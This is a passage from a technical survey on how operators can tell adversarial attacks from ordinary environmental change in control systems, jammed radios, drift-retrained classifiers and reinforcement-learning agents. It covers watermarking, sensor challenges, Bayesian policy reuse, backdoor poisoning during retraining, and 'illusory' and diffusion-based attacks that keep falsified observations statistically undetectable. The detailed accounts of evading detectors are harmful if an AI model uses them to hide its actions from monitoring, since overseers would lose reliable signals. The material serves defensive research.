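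Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli introduced such a method for replay attacks, and *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys the work that followed. The controller adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its normal commands. If a heater's controller raises and lowers the power slightly at random, a thermometer in the room should show matching small changes. A recording from last week shows the effects of last week's signal, so its changes don't match today's signal.

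To use this, the operator needs a model that predicts each reading from the commands and earlier readings. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. The operator squares recent residuals, divides them by their normal variance, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. For a system with one sensor and one control input, the average of each term is 1 in normal operation. Under a replay attack, it settles at

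1 + 2b²c²q / (s(1 − a²))

where q is the variance of the watermark, b is how strongly a command moves the state of the system, c is how strongly the state moves the sensor, and s is the normal variance of the residual. The number a describes how long errors last in the operator's predictions. When the recording begins, the predictions disagree with it, and a is the factor by which this disagreement is multiplied at each step.

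If the absolute value of a is 1 or more, the disagreement doesn't fade. If it grows, an ordinary detector eventually detects the attack, even without a watermark. If the absolute value of a is below 1, the disagreement fades and the predictions come to match the recording. With no watermark, q is zero, the average returns to 1, and the detector raises alarms no more often than in normal operation. By the condition for an informative defence, passive observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1. With a watermark, each new command creates a new disagreement. If b, c and q are 1, s is 2 and a is 0.5, the average under attack is about 2.3, which the operator can distinguish from 1 after enough readings.

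The watermark makes control less precise because it moves the commands away from their best values. Mo and Sinopoli showed that both this loss of precision and the increase in the average squared residual are proportional to the watermark's variance. Doubling q in the example would raise the average to about 3.7 and double the loss. The designer can fix the loss and look for the watermark that makes attacks easiest to detect, or fix the detectability and minimise the loss. Both approaches give a watermark of the same shape, and only its strength differs.

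The radio's operator runs a probe only after performance drops, but a replay attack hides the drop because the readings continue to look normal. The watermark therefore has to be running before anything seems wrong. To limit the resulting loss of control performance, *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes using the watermark only periodically. Liu and colleagues' survey covers another method, transforming the readings at the sensor and undoing the transformation at the receiver. This does not reduce control performance when there is no attack, but it requires equipment at both ends.

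### Silence as a challenge

PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, uses a probe that lasts only milliseconds. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe an extended version and test it on a type of sensor that measures wheel speed for a car's antilock brakes. The sensor creates a magnetic field, and a toothed metal ring on the wheel disturbs the field at a frequency that depends on the wheel's speed. An attacker with a magnetic coil nearby can add a false frequency and make the brakes respond to the wrong speed.

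PyCRA turns the sensor's field off at random moments. The ring can't produce a signal by itself, so anything the sensor measures while the field is off should come from somewhere else. An attacker who notices that the field is off can turn off the coil too, but not instantly, because the current takes time to die away. The random timing also prevents the attacker from turning it off in advance.

The sensor's own field also takes time to fade, which could hide the attacker's signal. Shoukry and colleagues therefore modelled how the field fades and subtracted the model's prediction from the measurement. In one example, the sensor's field took 35 milliseconds to fade, while the attacker's signal took only 2 to stop. After the subtraction, those 2 milliseconds of the attacker's signal stood out.

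Shoukry and colleagues ran more than 30 experiments with a ring from a Mazda car, turning at a steady rate that produced a 71 Hz signal, while the attacker's frequency swept from 60 to over 400 Hz. When the sensor took 10,000 measurements a second, it could accurately tell an attacked signal from a normal one if the attacker needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 measurements a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. From a survey of commercial parts, they concluded that any coil powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop. The method's security depends on the attacker being slow to stop, much as the radio test depends on the jammer being slow to learn a new policy.

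PyCRA can also find the true speed during an attack. If the measured signal contains two frequencies, the sensor checks which one fades as the model predicts when the field turns off, and keeps that one. In more than 90 experiments, the attacker's delay usually had to be 10 to 15 milliseconds for the sensor to identify the attacked frequencies accurately, much longer than detection alone required. The radio operator has no comparable method, since detecting a jammer does not reveal which channel it will block next.

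### What a changed environment does to these probes

Watermarks and silences are more precise than the orthogonal policies because each comes with a detailed prediction of the normal response, but that prediction can become outdated. When a heater or a sensor ages, its response no longer matches the model, and the operator may wrongly diagnose an attack. The radio test, by contrast, is designed to reveal an outdated model. If the radio's channels change, the orthogonal policies fail and the operator correctly diagnoses a change.

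Shoukry and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and ageing can widen the gap between model and sensor. The operator then has to raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes an attack harder to detect. They reduce the problem by measuring the installed sensor's normal errors and setting the threshold to match. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) go further by designing a watermark for a system whose parameters the operator doesn't know. Their method estimates the parameters while the system runs and adjusts the watermark as the estimates improve, and they prove that it converges to the best design. If the updates continued during a replay attack, however, the model would learn from false readings, which is also why retraining is risky.

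An operator could sometimes tell an aged system from a replay by examining the residuals more closely. If a heater has lost half its strength, the thermometer readings still follow today's watermark, but half as strongly, whereas recorded readings don't follow it at all. But a dead heater would also leave the readings unrelated to the watermark, so the operator would still have to check for a breakdown. Similarly, a residual during PyCRA's silence means that something else is producing a magnetic field, which could be an attacker's coil or a badly shielded motor.

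### Choosing a probe that gives a fast answer

Since testing costs performance, the operator wants an answer quickly. Statisticians study a related problem called quickest change detection. A process changes at an unknown time Γ, and an observer who sees noisy data raises an alarm at time τ. The aim is to minimise the average delay

E[max(τ − Γ, 0)]

while keeping the probability of a false alarm, P(τ < Γ), below a limit α. A stricter limit on false alarms means a longer delay, because the observer has to average out more noise.

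Shoukry and colleagues apply this theory to the attacker, who must detect when the sensor goes silent and when it starts again in order to stay hidden. PyCRA makes the restart harder to detect by bringing the field back at reduced strength for a random time. If the sensor divides the field's strength by β, the attacker needs β² times as long to detect it with the same reliability, so halving the strength quadruples the delay. An attacker who restarts too early is exposed. If this happens with probability α at each challenge, the probability of exposure over K challenges is at least 1 − (1 − α)^K. With a 1% risk at each challenge, this lower bound is about 63% after 100 challenges.

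The operator's choice of probe matters as much as the choice of alarm threshold, because the probe determines how different the data look under the two causes. The weak field slows the attacker's detection by making the data before and after the restart more alike, whereas an operator wants a probe that makes the data under the two causes less alike. Research on watermarks weighs how fast a watermark reveals attacks against how much it degrades control. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), for example, proposes building the watermark from a randomly delayed copy of the system's estimated state instead of from independent noise. The paper presents this as a promising way to improve both detection speed and control performance, although the design is much harder to analyse.

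The same balance can be worked out for the radio by measuring losses against the imitation defence's 90% accuracy. In an illustrative comparison of two probes, the orthogonal policies achieve 52% accuracy under attack and 2% after a change, while a more robust pair of policies might achieve 60% and 30%. Under attack, the robust pair loses fewer transmissions per slot, 0.30 instead of 0.38. But each slot adds only about 0.19 to the score for an attack, compared with 1.35 for the orthogonal policies, so the robust pair takes about 16 slots to reach odds of 20 to 1 instead of two or three. The robust pair therefore loses nearly five transmissions before reaching those odds, while the orthogonal policies lose about one because the operator can stop using them sooner.

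## What the course of recovery adds

The tests so far measure only the share of a probe's slots that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half of its slots may succeed at a steady rate, or it may fail throughout the first half of the period and succeed throughout the second. If an attack and a changed environment tend to produce different courses of recovery, an operator whose agent keeps learning could use the course to help distinguish them without running a probe.

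### Four features of a recovery

An operator can measure how soon accuracy starts to rise after a drop, how fast it rises, the level it reaches, and how much it fluctuates.

When a radio's channels switch to a new, fixed rotation order, the radio starts to improve once it has collected enough results from that order, and each update builds on the last. If the new order is no harder to learn, accuracy settles near its old level and stays there. Against a jammer that keeps learning, accuracy should instead rise in bursts and fall again, because every improvement in the radio's policy gives the jammer something new to learn.

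| Feature | Changed environment that then stays still | Jammer that keeps learning | Harmless causes of the jammer's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Once the agent has enough new results | Whenever the jammer pauses or falls behind | Interference that stops by itself |
| Speed | Gradual, at the pace of the agent's learning | Sudden if the jammer pauses | A return to familiar conditions |
| Level | Near the old one, if the new conditions are as easy | Lower | A harder environment |
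| Fluctuation | About the same as before the drop | Repeated collapses | Noisy observations, or an environment that keeps changing |

These predictions assume that the jammer attacks continuously, but the jammer Wang and colleagues trained regularly stopped jamming to listen. During these pauses, the radio's old policy worked again, and accuracy recovered as it would after a temporary fault. An operator who saw only one such recovery could reasonably conclude that the problem was over.

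If the operator has a copy of the policy from before the drop, they can feed the same recorded observations to the old and current policies and compare the channels they pick. If accuracy has returned and the choices are mostly the same, the agent is succeeding with its old behaviour, so the channel order can't have changed for good. Either the cause was temporary or a jammer has paused. If the choices differ, the agent has adapted, which it might do after an attack or a change in the environment.

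### Radios that recover under attack

The predictions also assume that the jammer keeps up with the agent. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a transmitter facing a reactive jammer that responds only to signals above a threshold. In the simplest version, the transmitter used one channel and chose only its power, from 0 to 1. The jammer changed position every 5,000 episodes of 200 slots each, and it received the transmitter's signal twice as strongly from the nearer position.

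When the jammer moved nearer, it blocked far more transmissions and the transmitter's reward dropped suddenly. The transmitter then learned to lower its power until the jammer no longer detected it, and the reward rose again within a few episodes. Over all 20,000 episodes, its total reward was about 36,600 when the jammer's sensing was free of noise, compared with about 430 for a transmitter that always used full power. The table predicts a quick, lasting recovery like this for a changed environment, but here a jammer was active throughout.

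The level at which the reward settles is no easier to interpret. The reward in this version is log₂(1 + SINR), and the noise at the receiver is 0.1. A jammer that didn't jam in the previous slot ignores signals below 0.2. While the jammer is far away, the transmitter can therefore use a power just under 0.4 and earn about log₂(1 + 0.4/0.1), or 2.3 per slot. When the jammer is near, the transmitter has to stay just under 0.2 and earns about 1.6. Even a perfectly adapted transmitter's reward therefore settles about a third lower after the jammer approaches. But a transmitter at power 0.4 would lose just as much if an obstacle halved the signal reaching the receiver.

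Fluctuation can come from what the agent observes. In a version where the transmitter also chose its signal encoding, Sagduyu and colleagues first let it observe whether the jammer had blocked the last transmission, then gave it only the total received power. With only the received power, the transmitter's choices and results fluctuated more, and its total reward was about 3% lower with one channel and 10% lower with two. The jammer followed the same rules in both cases.

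Zhang and colleagues measured how the level depends on the jammer's pace. Their user picks one of 10 channels every 10 milliseconds, while a learning jammer blocks three neighbouring channels and a second jammer sweeps across the band in a fixed pattern. The user's agent learns which channel to pick and also learns to predict how strong the signals on each channel will be. Learning to predict signal strength reduced the training the agent needed by up to 70% compared with standard deep reinforcement learning.

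The user reached about 95% of full throughput when the learning jammer kept a fixed policy, but only about 70% when the jammer updated as often as the user. How far throughput recovers therefore depends on how well the jammer keeps up with the user. At 95%, an operator could hardly tell the jammer from a harmless new environment, but would have little need to, because retraining works in both cases.

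A lasting shortfall is harder to explain because the new environment may simply be more difficult. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, one type of agent never regained its old level even though nobody was attacking. The operator could test for a learning opponent by pausing the agent's updates. In a more difficult but stable environment, accuracy should stay about the same. Against a jammer that is still learning, accuracy should fall as the jammer adapts to the agent's fixed policy. An environment that keeps drifting would cause a similar fall, so the test can detect ongoing change but can't show that an adversary is causing it.

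### Recognising a situation by the policy that works

An agent can also recover by loading a policy it already has, and which policy works is a clue to what has happened. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an agent that has a library of policies and a few trials to find one that suits a new task. Its examples include a museum display that adjusts to each visitor and a base station that sends drones to look for poachers in a wildlife reserve. The method is the same in both cases, although only the poachers have a reason to defeat it.

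Before deployment, the agent runs every policy in every type of situation it knows and records how likely each result is. When it meets a new task, it starts with a belief β(τ), the probability of each type τ. It runs a policy π, observes a result σ, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

β_new(τ) = P(σ | τ, π) · β_old(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(σ | τ′, π) · β_old(τ′)

The result of a trial can be its total reward, each separate reward, or a full record of states and actions. One trial also gives the agent information about policies it hasn't tried. Rosman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot golfer that has four clubs but only three shots. When a shot lands far beyond the hole, the robot learns that a shorter club would do better.

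Suppose the radio's operator has the orthogonal policies and also a policy stored from last year, when the channels followed a different order. The operator considers three explanations for a drop in performance. The numbers are illustrative, and "recovery" means that accuracy passes a cutoff fixed in advance.

| Explanation | Belief at the start | Chance of recovery with last year's policy | Chance of recovery with the orthogonal policies |
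|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's channel order has returned | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Jammer | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Faulty receiver | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The operator tries last year's policy and accuracy doesn't recover. Multiplying each starting belief by the chance of that result gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the old order, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a jammer and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for a faulty receiver. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives new beliefs of 7.5%, 45% and 47.5%.

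The operator then tries the orthogonal policies. If accuracy recovers, the same calculation raises the probability of a jammer to about 93%. If it doesn't, a faulty receiver becomes the most likely explanation, at about 74%. The second trial alone would have given the operator a much weaker case for either conclusion.

The order of the trials also matters. One of the selection rules in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* gives each policy the score

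expected reward − κ · H

where H is the uncertainty that the trial is expected to leave and κ sets how much weight this gets. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ β(τ) log₂ β(τ), which is zero when one explanation is certain. The beliefs in the table start at 1.37 bits. On average, trying last year's policy first would leave 0.72 bits, and trying the orthogonal policies first would leave 1.02. Last year's policy also has the better chance of restoring accuracy, 60% against 20%, so both parts of the score favour it.

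The method can tell two causes apart only if some policy in the library earns a clearly different reward under each. Rosman and colleagues put two tasks in the same type when every policy in the library earns nearly the same reward on both, so a jammer and a new channel order that hurt every stored policy equally belong to one type. The beliefs always add up to 100%, so if the true cause isn't on the list, the calculation divides all the probability among the wrong ones. If a result is unlikely under every listed cause, the list may be missing one.

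### Opponents that switch strategy

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes BPR+, an extension of Bayesian policy reuse for opponents that may change strategy partway through a task. BPR+ starts with no stored models and learns one of its current opponent. When its performance drops, it infers that the opponent has switched strategies and stores the model so that it can respond at once, instead of learning again, if the old strategy returns.

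Another method, DriftER ("drift based on error rate"), uses ideas from research on changing data streams. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, prove that it detects an opponent's switches with high probability. They also report that it did better than earlier methods in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market. But the method assumes that there is an opponent, and the agent's errors could rise in the same way if the rules of the game changed instead.

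Some switches don't show up in the agent's results. The transmitter that has learned to stay below a nearby jammer's threshold earns about 1.6 per slot. If the jammer left, the transmitter would still earn 1.6 at that power, so its reward wouldn't show that the attack had ended, even though full power would now earn log₂(1 + 1/0.1), or about 3.5.

Drift exploration is meant to expose such hidden switches. The simplest form is epsilon-greedy exploration, which this transmitter still used at the end of training, with ε at 1%. A more targeted form records when the agent last tried each action in each state. After a set number of rounds without a trial, it resets the action's estimated reward in that state to the highest possible value, so the agent tries the action again and corrects the estimate. During an attack, these trials reduce the reward somewhat, because a transmitter that tests full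 power while the jammer is still there will be jammed.

Relying on reward for detection has other weaknesses. According to *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), it limits BPR+ to tasks divided into episodes with consistent rewards. Opponents that reason about the agent are harder to handle. In the experiments of *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), an agent based on policy reuse failed when its opponent switched to a strategy that also used policy reuse. The paper's proposed method did much better against such opponents, but it took longer to recognise a simpler opponent and did slightly worse against it. DiGiovanni (2021) warns that an opponent may try to teach an agent false beliefs about the opponent's future behaviour, and that an agent that fails to adapt can keep losing at a constant rate.

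### When the attacker supplies the training data

A radio learns from its own transmissions, but many classifiers retrain on data from outsiders, which lets an attacker shape the recovery as well as the drop. For example, a group of accounts might start reporting a newspaper's newsletters as spam to a filter that retrains on users' reports. The filter's accuracy, measured against those reports, falls. After retraining, the filter blocks the newsletters and its measured accuracy returns to its old level. All four features of this recovery fit a real change in what counts as spam, but the filter now makes more mistakes than before. The operator can discover this only with labels from a trusted source, such as a sample of messages that staff have checked.

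Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, divide such attacks into two types:

- In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate false examples, for instance with wrong labels. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this won't trigger a false drift alarm, but it can slow or exaggerate the classifier's adaptation to a real change.
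- In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a consistent pattern that looks like a real change. This can make a classifier adapt when nothing has changed, or cancel its adaptation to a real change.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. The network reconstructs familiar examples well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector averages the reconstruction error over small batches of data and calculates the trend in this average. It then tests whether the trend up to one batch helps to forecast the trend at the next, and reports drift if it doesn't. Korycki and Krawczyk modified the network to resist poisoning by reducing the influence of extreme examples on its updates and switching off inputs that appear corrupted.

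They tested the detector on 12 data streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. For instance-based poisoning, they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. These patterns totaled at most 25,000 examples, or about 2.5% of the smallest streams, but did more damage than the wrong labels.

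To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk define a relative loss of robustness,

(M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is performance on clean data and M_l is performance at attack level l. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the loss is 0.2. By this formula lower values should be better, but the paper treats higher values as better. Its scores make more sense as the share of performance that remains, which would be 0.8 in this example.

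On that reading, the new detector kept an average of 0.82 across the 12 streams under wrong labels and 0.75 under false patterns, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best-ranked of five older detectors. On a stream of network intrusion data with false patterns, the unmodified network scored 0.26. Either of the two changes to the network alone raised this to between 0.53 and 0.62, and both together raised it to 0.72.

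These scores measure how well a classifier performs when the detector decides when it should adapt, not how often the detector correctly identifies a change as real or malicious. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect real drift to make up a growing share of the data, while attacks come and go and remain a small share. An attacker who gradually increases the poisoning, as in the attack on the Abilene traffic detector, would not fit that expectation.

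#### Sorting the data before retraining

Another approach is to examine each new example before the classifier learns from it. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) tests this on classifiers that label network traffic as harmless or malicious. In a backdoor attack, the attacker hides a small pattern, called a trigger, in some harmless training examples. The classifier learns to treat anything with the trigger as harmless, and the attacker then adds the trigger to malicious traffic. Traffic with the trigger and traffic from a newly installed program both differ from the original training data, so a drift detector could select either for retraining.

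One method replaces some of an example's most important features with those of a randomly chosen malicious example and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If only the trigger makes a malicious example look harmless, damaging the trigger should change the output sharply. The test works on a single example, so the operator doesn't have to wait for performance to drop or recover.

In one test, the classifier had not been trained on Gmail traffic. With 100 features replaced, its output changed by about 225% for examples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When the new traffic came from a botnet called Tinba, the method still detected the trigger but didn't distinguish new traffic from familiar traffic. The method worked best with a threshold of about 140% to 160%. Gmail traffic averaged about 150%, so at that threshold the method would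 probably reject a good deal of harmless new traffic that the classifier needs to learn.

Tools designed for only one of the two problems did worse. DUBIOUS, which looks for triggers, had an error rate of 32% on familiar kinds of traffic and 72% on the unseen Gmail traffic. CADE, which looks for drift, couldn't reliably separate drifting examples from poisoned ones in a second experiment with Android malware.

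An attacker may also try to fool the drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated a company whose staff inspect the 500 most-drifted samples out of about 6,200 in one month of a dataset. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and it isn't among those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the company's initial training data and uses it to build substitute models to test attacks on.

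Larger changes to malware generally make it easier to get past a classifier. Against CADE, however, very large changes lowered the attacker's overall success. CADE measures how far a sample lies from the centre of each known class, and these changes moved the malware away from the harmless class. Large changes could help the attacker against Transcendent, a detector that uses the distance from the boundary between the classes, because a sample far on the harmless side doesn't count as drifting.

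The company also retrains on the samples that have drifted furthest, so an attacker can get poisoned samples into the training data by making them look new. But adding more of them sometimes lowered the attacker's success. CADE's network has to reconstruct each sample, and keeping many similar samples distinct pushed those with the trigger so far from the centre of the harmless class that they counted as drifting. The number of drift alarms is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, since an attack with a moderate number of poisoned samples may do more harm than one with many, while raising fewer alarms.

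### Which features are evidence of a cause

The speed and extent of a recovery mostly show how well the agent can learn under present conditions, and are weak evidence of why its accuracy fell. An agent can quickly return to its old level after the environment changes or when a jammer learns slowly, and so can a classifier that has learned an attacker's false labels. A slow or partial recovery may be due to a capable jammer or a hard environment. The operator can still use speed and extent to judge whether retraining is working, provided the measure of accuracy is trustworthy.

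The start of a recovery is better evidence of the cause when the operator knows what the agent was doing at the time. If accuracy repeatedly returns as soon as the agent loads a particular stored policy, that policy probably produced the recovery, and the cause of the drop is more likely to be one the policy was expected to handle. If accuracy returns while the agent's choices are the same as before the drop, the agent's learning doesn't explain the recovery.

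Drops in accuracy are informative when they follow the agent's successes. Suppose accuracy recovers three times and collapses within 300 slots each time. If collapses happened at random, once every 3,000 slots on average, the chance of one within 300 slots of a given recovery would be just under 10%, and the chance of this happening three times in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. Random interference would then be a poor explanation, but a nearby machine that switches on and off on a fixed schedule could produce the same record.

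To tell the machine from a jammer like the one Wang and colleagues trained, the operator can switch on a defence at random times. That jammer ends its attack early when the radio's accuracy rises above 30%, so the defence would shorten its cycles of interference but would not change the machine's schedule.

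## How an adversary can mislead the test

Wang and colleagues trained their jammer without information about the diagnostic test or exposure to the orthogonal policies. A real adversary might know about both. It could also gain from a wrong diagnosis, because retraining the radio under attack makes the damage worse. Such an adversary could try to mislead the test in at least three ways. Wang and colleagues tested none of them, so nobody knows how well each would work.

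| What the adversary does | Result of the probe | Wrong diagnosis | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferes so broadly that every policy fails | Accuracy stays low | The environment has changed | Retrains under attack, with no defence running |
| Learns the orthogonal policies before the test | Accuracy stays low | The environment has changed | Retrains under attack, with no defence running |
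| Goes quiet during the test | Accuracy returns to its unjammed level | A temporary fault has passed | Goes back to the main policy and stops investigating |

### Three untested weaknesses

The orthogonal policies protect the radio from a jammer that has to predict its choices. A jammer that blocks most channels at once doesn't need to predict anything. Without jamming, the two policies succeed in about 76% of slots on average, so if a jammer blocks m of the 16 channels at random, accuracy is about

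0.76 × (1 − m/16)

The jammer has to block 13 channels to push this below 18%, the cutoff in the earlier illustration. The jammer in the 2020 experiment could block only one. Blocking so many channels takes a lot of power. It is also conspicuous, because an operator who measured signal strength, as Xu and colleagues did, would find strong interference on nearly every channel.

An operator who relied on the probe alone would start retraining the radio, which would gradually erase a sound policy. When the jammer stopped, the radio might have to relearn a rotation that had never changed. The operator could limit this damage by saving a copy of the main policy before retraining and trying it again from time to time.

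An adversary that already knows the orthogonal policies, perhaps from stolen files or from watching earlier tests, can defeat them with much less power. The group's actor-critic jammer needs to watch the radio for about 10,000 slots to form a stable policy from scratch. One 8,000-slot test, the length used in the published demonstration, would expose the orthogonal policies for nearly that long, though the time is split between the two. With 100-slot tests, it would take about 100 tests to reach 10,000 slots.

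An adversary who knows only one of the two policies could also mislead the operator. One policy would fail while the other worked normally, as can happen when the environment partly changes. An operator who kept separate records for the two policies would then have a false reason to retrain.

If the jammer goes quiet during the test, the operator would reach the right diagnosis under the published procedure, which counts any recovery as evidence of a jammer. But a careful operator would notice that accuracy was steady at about 76%, when it should fluctuate around 52% on a jammed radio. The operator might then try the main policy, find it 95% accurate, and conclude that a passing fault had caused the drop. The jammer could resume once the testing was over.

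The 2020 jammer already pauses once the radio recovers, so it would only have to wait longer to outlast a short test. But if the jammer goes quiet whenever the orthogonal policies are running, the operator can leave them running and keep 76% accuracy, compared with the 14% that the undefended radio averaged under attack.

### When attacked observations look normal

An adversary that can falsify what the agent observes has more ways to mislead the operator. Early attacks of this kind altered each observation separately, which made them easy to notice in a sequence. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that used this weakness. It predicted the next video frame from earlier frames and actions, then compared the action the agent would choose for the predicted frame with the one it would choose for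 the frame it received. A large difference suggested an attack.

The weakness of such a detector is that false observations can be consistent with one another. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied adversaries that make the agent fail while keeping its observations close to normal. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ_h P_attack(h) · ln( P_attack(h) / P_normal(h) )

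where h is a possible sequence of observations and actions, and the two probabilities are its chances with and without the attack. D is the average amount that one sequence adds to the running score for an attack over normal operation. The larger D is, the fewer sequences a detector needs. If D is zero, no detector that uses only these observations can do better than guessing. An illusory attack keeps D below a chosen limit, and a perfect one keeps it at zero.

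#### A world with one decision

In a one-step example by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the agent's average return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. The adversary does less damage with the illusory attack but stays hidden.

The world is in a rare state one third of the time and in a common state two thirds of the time. Each state has its own correct action, which earns 2 in the rare state and 1/2 in the common one. A wrong action earns nothing. An agent that sees the true state always acts correctly and earns

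1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An ordinary attacker always reports the opposite state, so the agent is always wrong and earns 0. But the agent now sees the rare state two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should. D is about 0.23, so a detector would typically need about 13 decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an attack.

To stay hidden, the attacker must report the rare state exactly one third of the time. It does the most damage by always reporting the common state when the rare one occurs, and reporting the rare state half the time when the common one occurs. The agent then sees each state as often as usual. It acts correctly only when the common state occurs and the attacker reports it truthfully. This happens a third of the time, so the agent earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

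The attacker can also accept a small risk of detection. If it misreports the common state 60% of the time instead of 50%, the agent's return falls from about 0.17 to 0.13. The agent then sees the rare state in 40% of decisions, D is about 0.01, and the detector needs about 300 decisions to reach the same odds. An attacker that expects to finish before then might prefer this to perfect concealment.

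#### What the missing reward would reveal

The agent in this framework doesn't observe its true reward during deployment. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that any reward it calculates depends on its actions and observations, and the adversary can falsify the observations. An operator who measured outcomes independently would see the drop in reward. In the one-step example, a reward of zero never occurs in normal operation but follows two thirds of decisions under the perfect attack.

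The cause would remain unclear, because a change in the world could also have made the same actions earn less. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that, as with a jammer whose policy stays fixed, some environment without an adversary would present the agent with the same learning problem. The operator may still consider such an environment very unlikely, since it could require a strange coincidence of changes, but that judgment has to come from knowledge of the world rather than the agent's data.

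Retraining on the true rewards would at first appear to confirm that the environment had changed. In the one-step example, the agent would learn to choose the common state's action whenever it saw the rare state, and the rare state's action whenever it saw the common one, which would raise its return from 1/6 to 5/6. If the adversary then stopped falsifying the reports, the agent would choose the wrong action every time and earn nothing, even though all its observations were true.

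The operator also makes a different comparison from the one D measures. To be mistaken for a changed environment, an attack has to produce observations like those of a plausible change, whether or not they look normal. The formula still applies if P_normal is replaced by the probability of each sequence after the change. Imitating a change might be easier for an adversary than perfect concealment, because the operator already expects something unusual and may not know what the changed environment should look like.

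### How well detectors and people did

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their detector was a small neural network that predicted each observation from the previous observation and action. It reported an attack when the difference between prediction and observation exceeded a threshold, which was set to give false alarms in about 3% of normal cases.

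| Condition | Share reported as attacked, across the four tasks |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3.1% to 3.4% |
| Ordinary attacks | 95% to 99.7% |
| Learned illusory attacks | 3.5% to 4.9% |
| Perfect illusory attacks | 3.1% to 3.6% |

The detector could hardly tell the illusory attacks from normal operation, but they still greatly reduced the agent's performance. In the pole task, its score fell from 500 to 9 under the learned illusory attack and to 30 under the perfect one. In the perfect attack, the agent saw a simulated pole that responded correctly to its actions, and it kept that pole upright while the real one fell. These results are for an agent without special training and for the larger of two limits on how far the learned attacks could alter an observation.

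Hiding the attack reduced the damage in other tasks. A simulated running robot scored about 2,600 without an attack, −180 under the learned illusory attack and −1,640 under an ordinary one. In a hopping task, the perfect attack lowered the score only from 958 to 679.

Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack, so perfect concealment isn't always possible. They also give an example in which an agent walks through a small grid containing a square of lava, and the adversary must show it false positions that are consistent with its movements. From one starting square, the adversary can lure the agent into the lava this way. From another, no consistent set of false positions leads there, so the adversary leaves the agent alone.

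The group also asked ten graduate students to watch short videos of two tasks and mark any that looked different from the normal system. The students marked 34% of the unattacked videos and 32% of those with illusory attacks, compared with more than 80% of those with ordinary attacks. The results suggest that people find illusory attacks hard to see, but with only about a hundred judgments of each kind of video, the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

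*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel of Markov decision processes*, by Russo and Proutiere (2022), deals with a related problem in which the adversary alters the agent's actions instead of its observations. This attack is closer to the jammer's, which leaves the radio's reports accurate but makes its transmissions fail.

### Realistic false images

Illusory attacks were developed on tasks where an observation is a short list of numbers. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method does not scale to images and proposes an attack called SHIFT that does. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to show the agent realistic scenes that lead it to act badly.

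Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. Both versions of the SHIFT attack make the car drive on. SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian from the image and leaves the rest of the scene almost unchanged, while SHIFT-I shows the car a whole imagined journey in which it has already passed the crossing.

In a driving simulator, an unattacked agent scored about 40. With SHIFT-I attacks at every step, none of the six agents tested scored more than 6.2, although five had defences. In the video game Freeway, an undefended agent scores 34 without an attack. An agent with a diffusion-based defence scored 27 to 31 under older attacks, 22 under SHIFT-O and 11 under SHIFT-I.

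Sun and colleagues measured realism with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, as Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector does. The reconstruction error was about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT and between 3.5 and 9.3 for the older attacks in the same test. But SHIFT also used an autoencoder of this kind to make its images more realistic, so it was partly designed to produce a low error. A detector that works differently might be better at detecting it.

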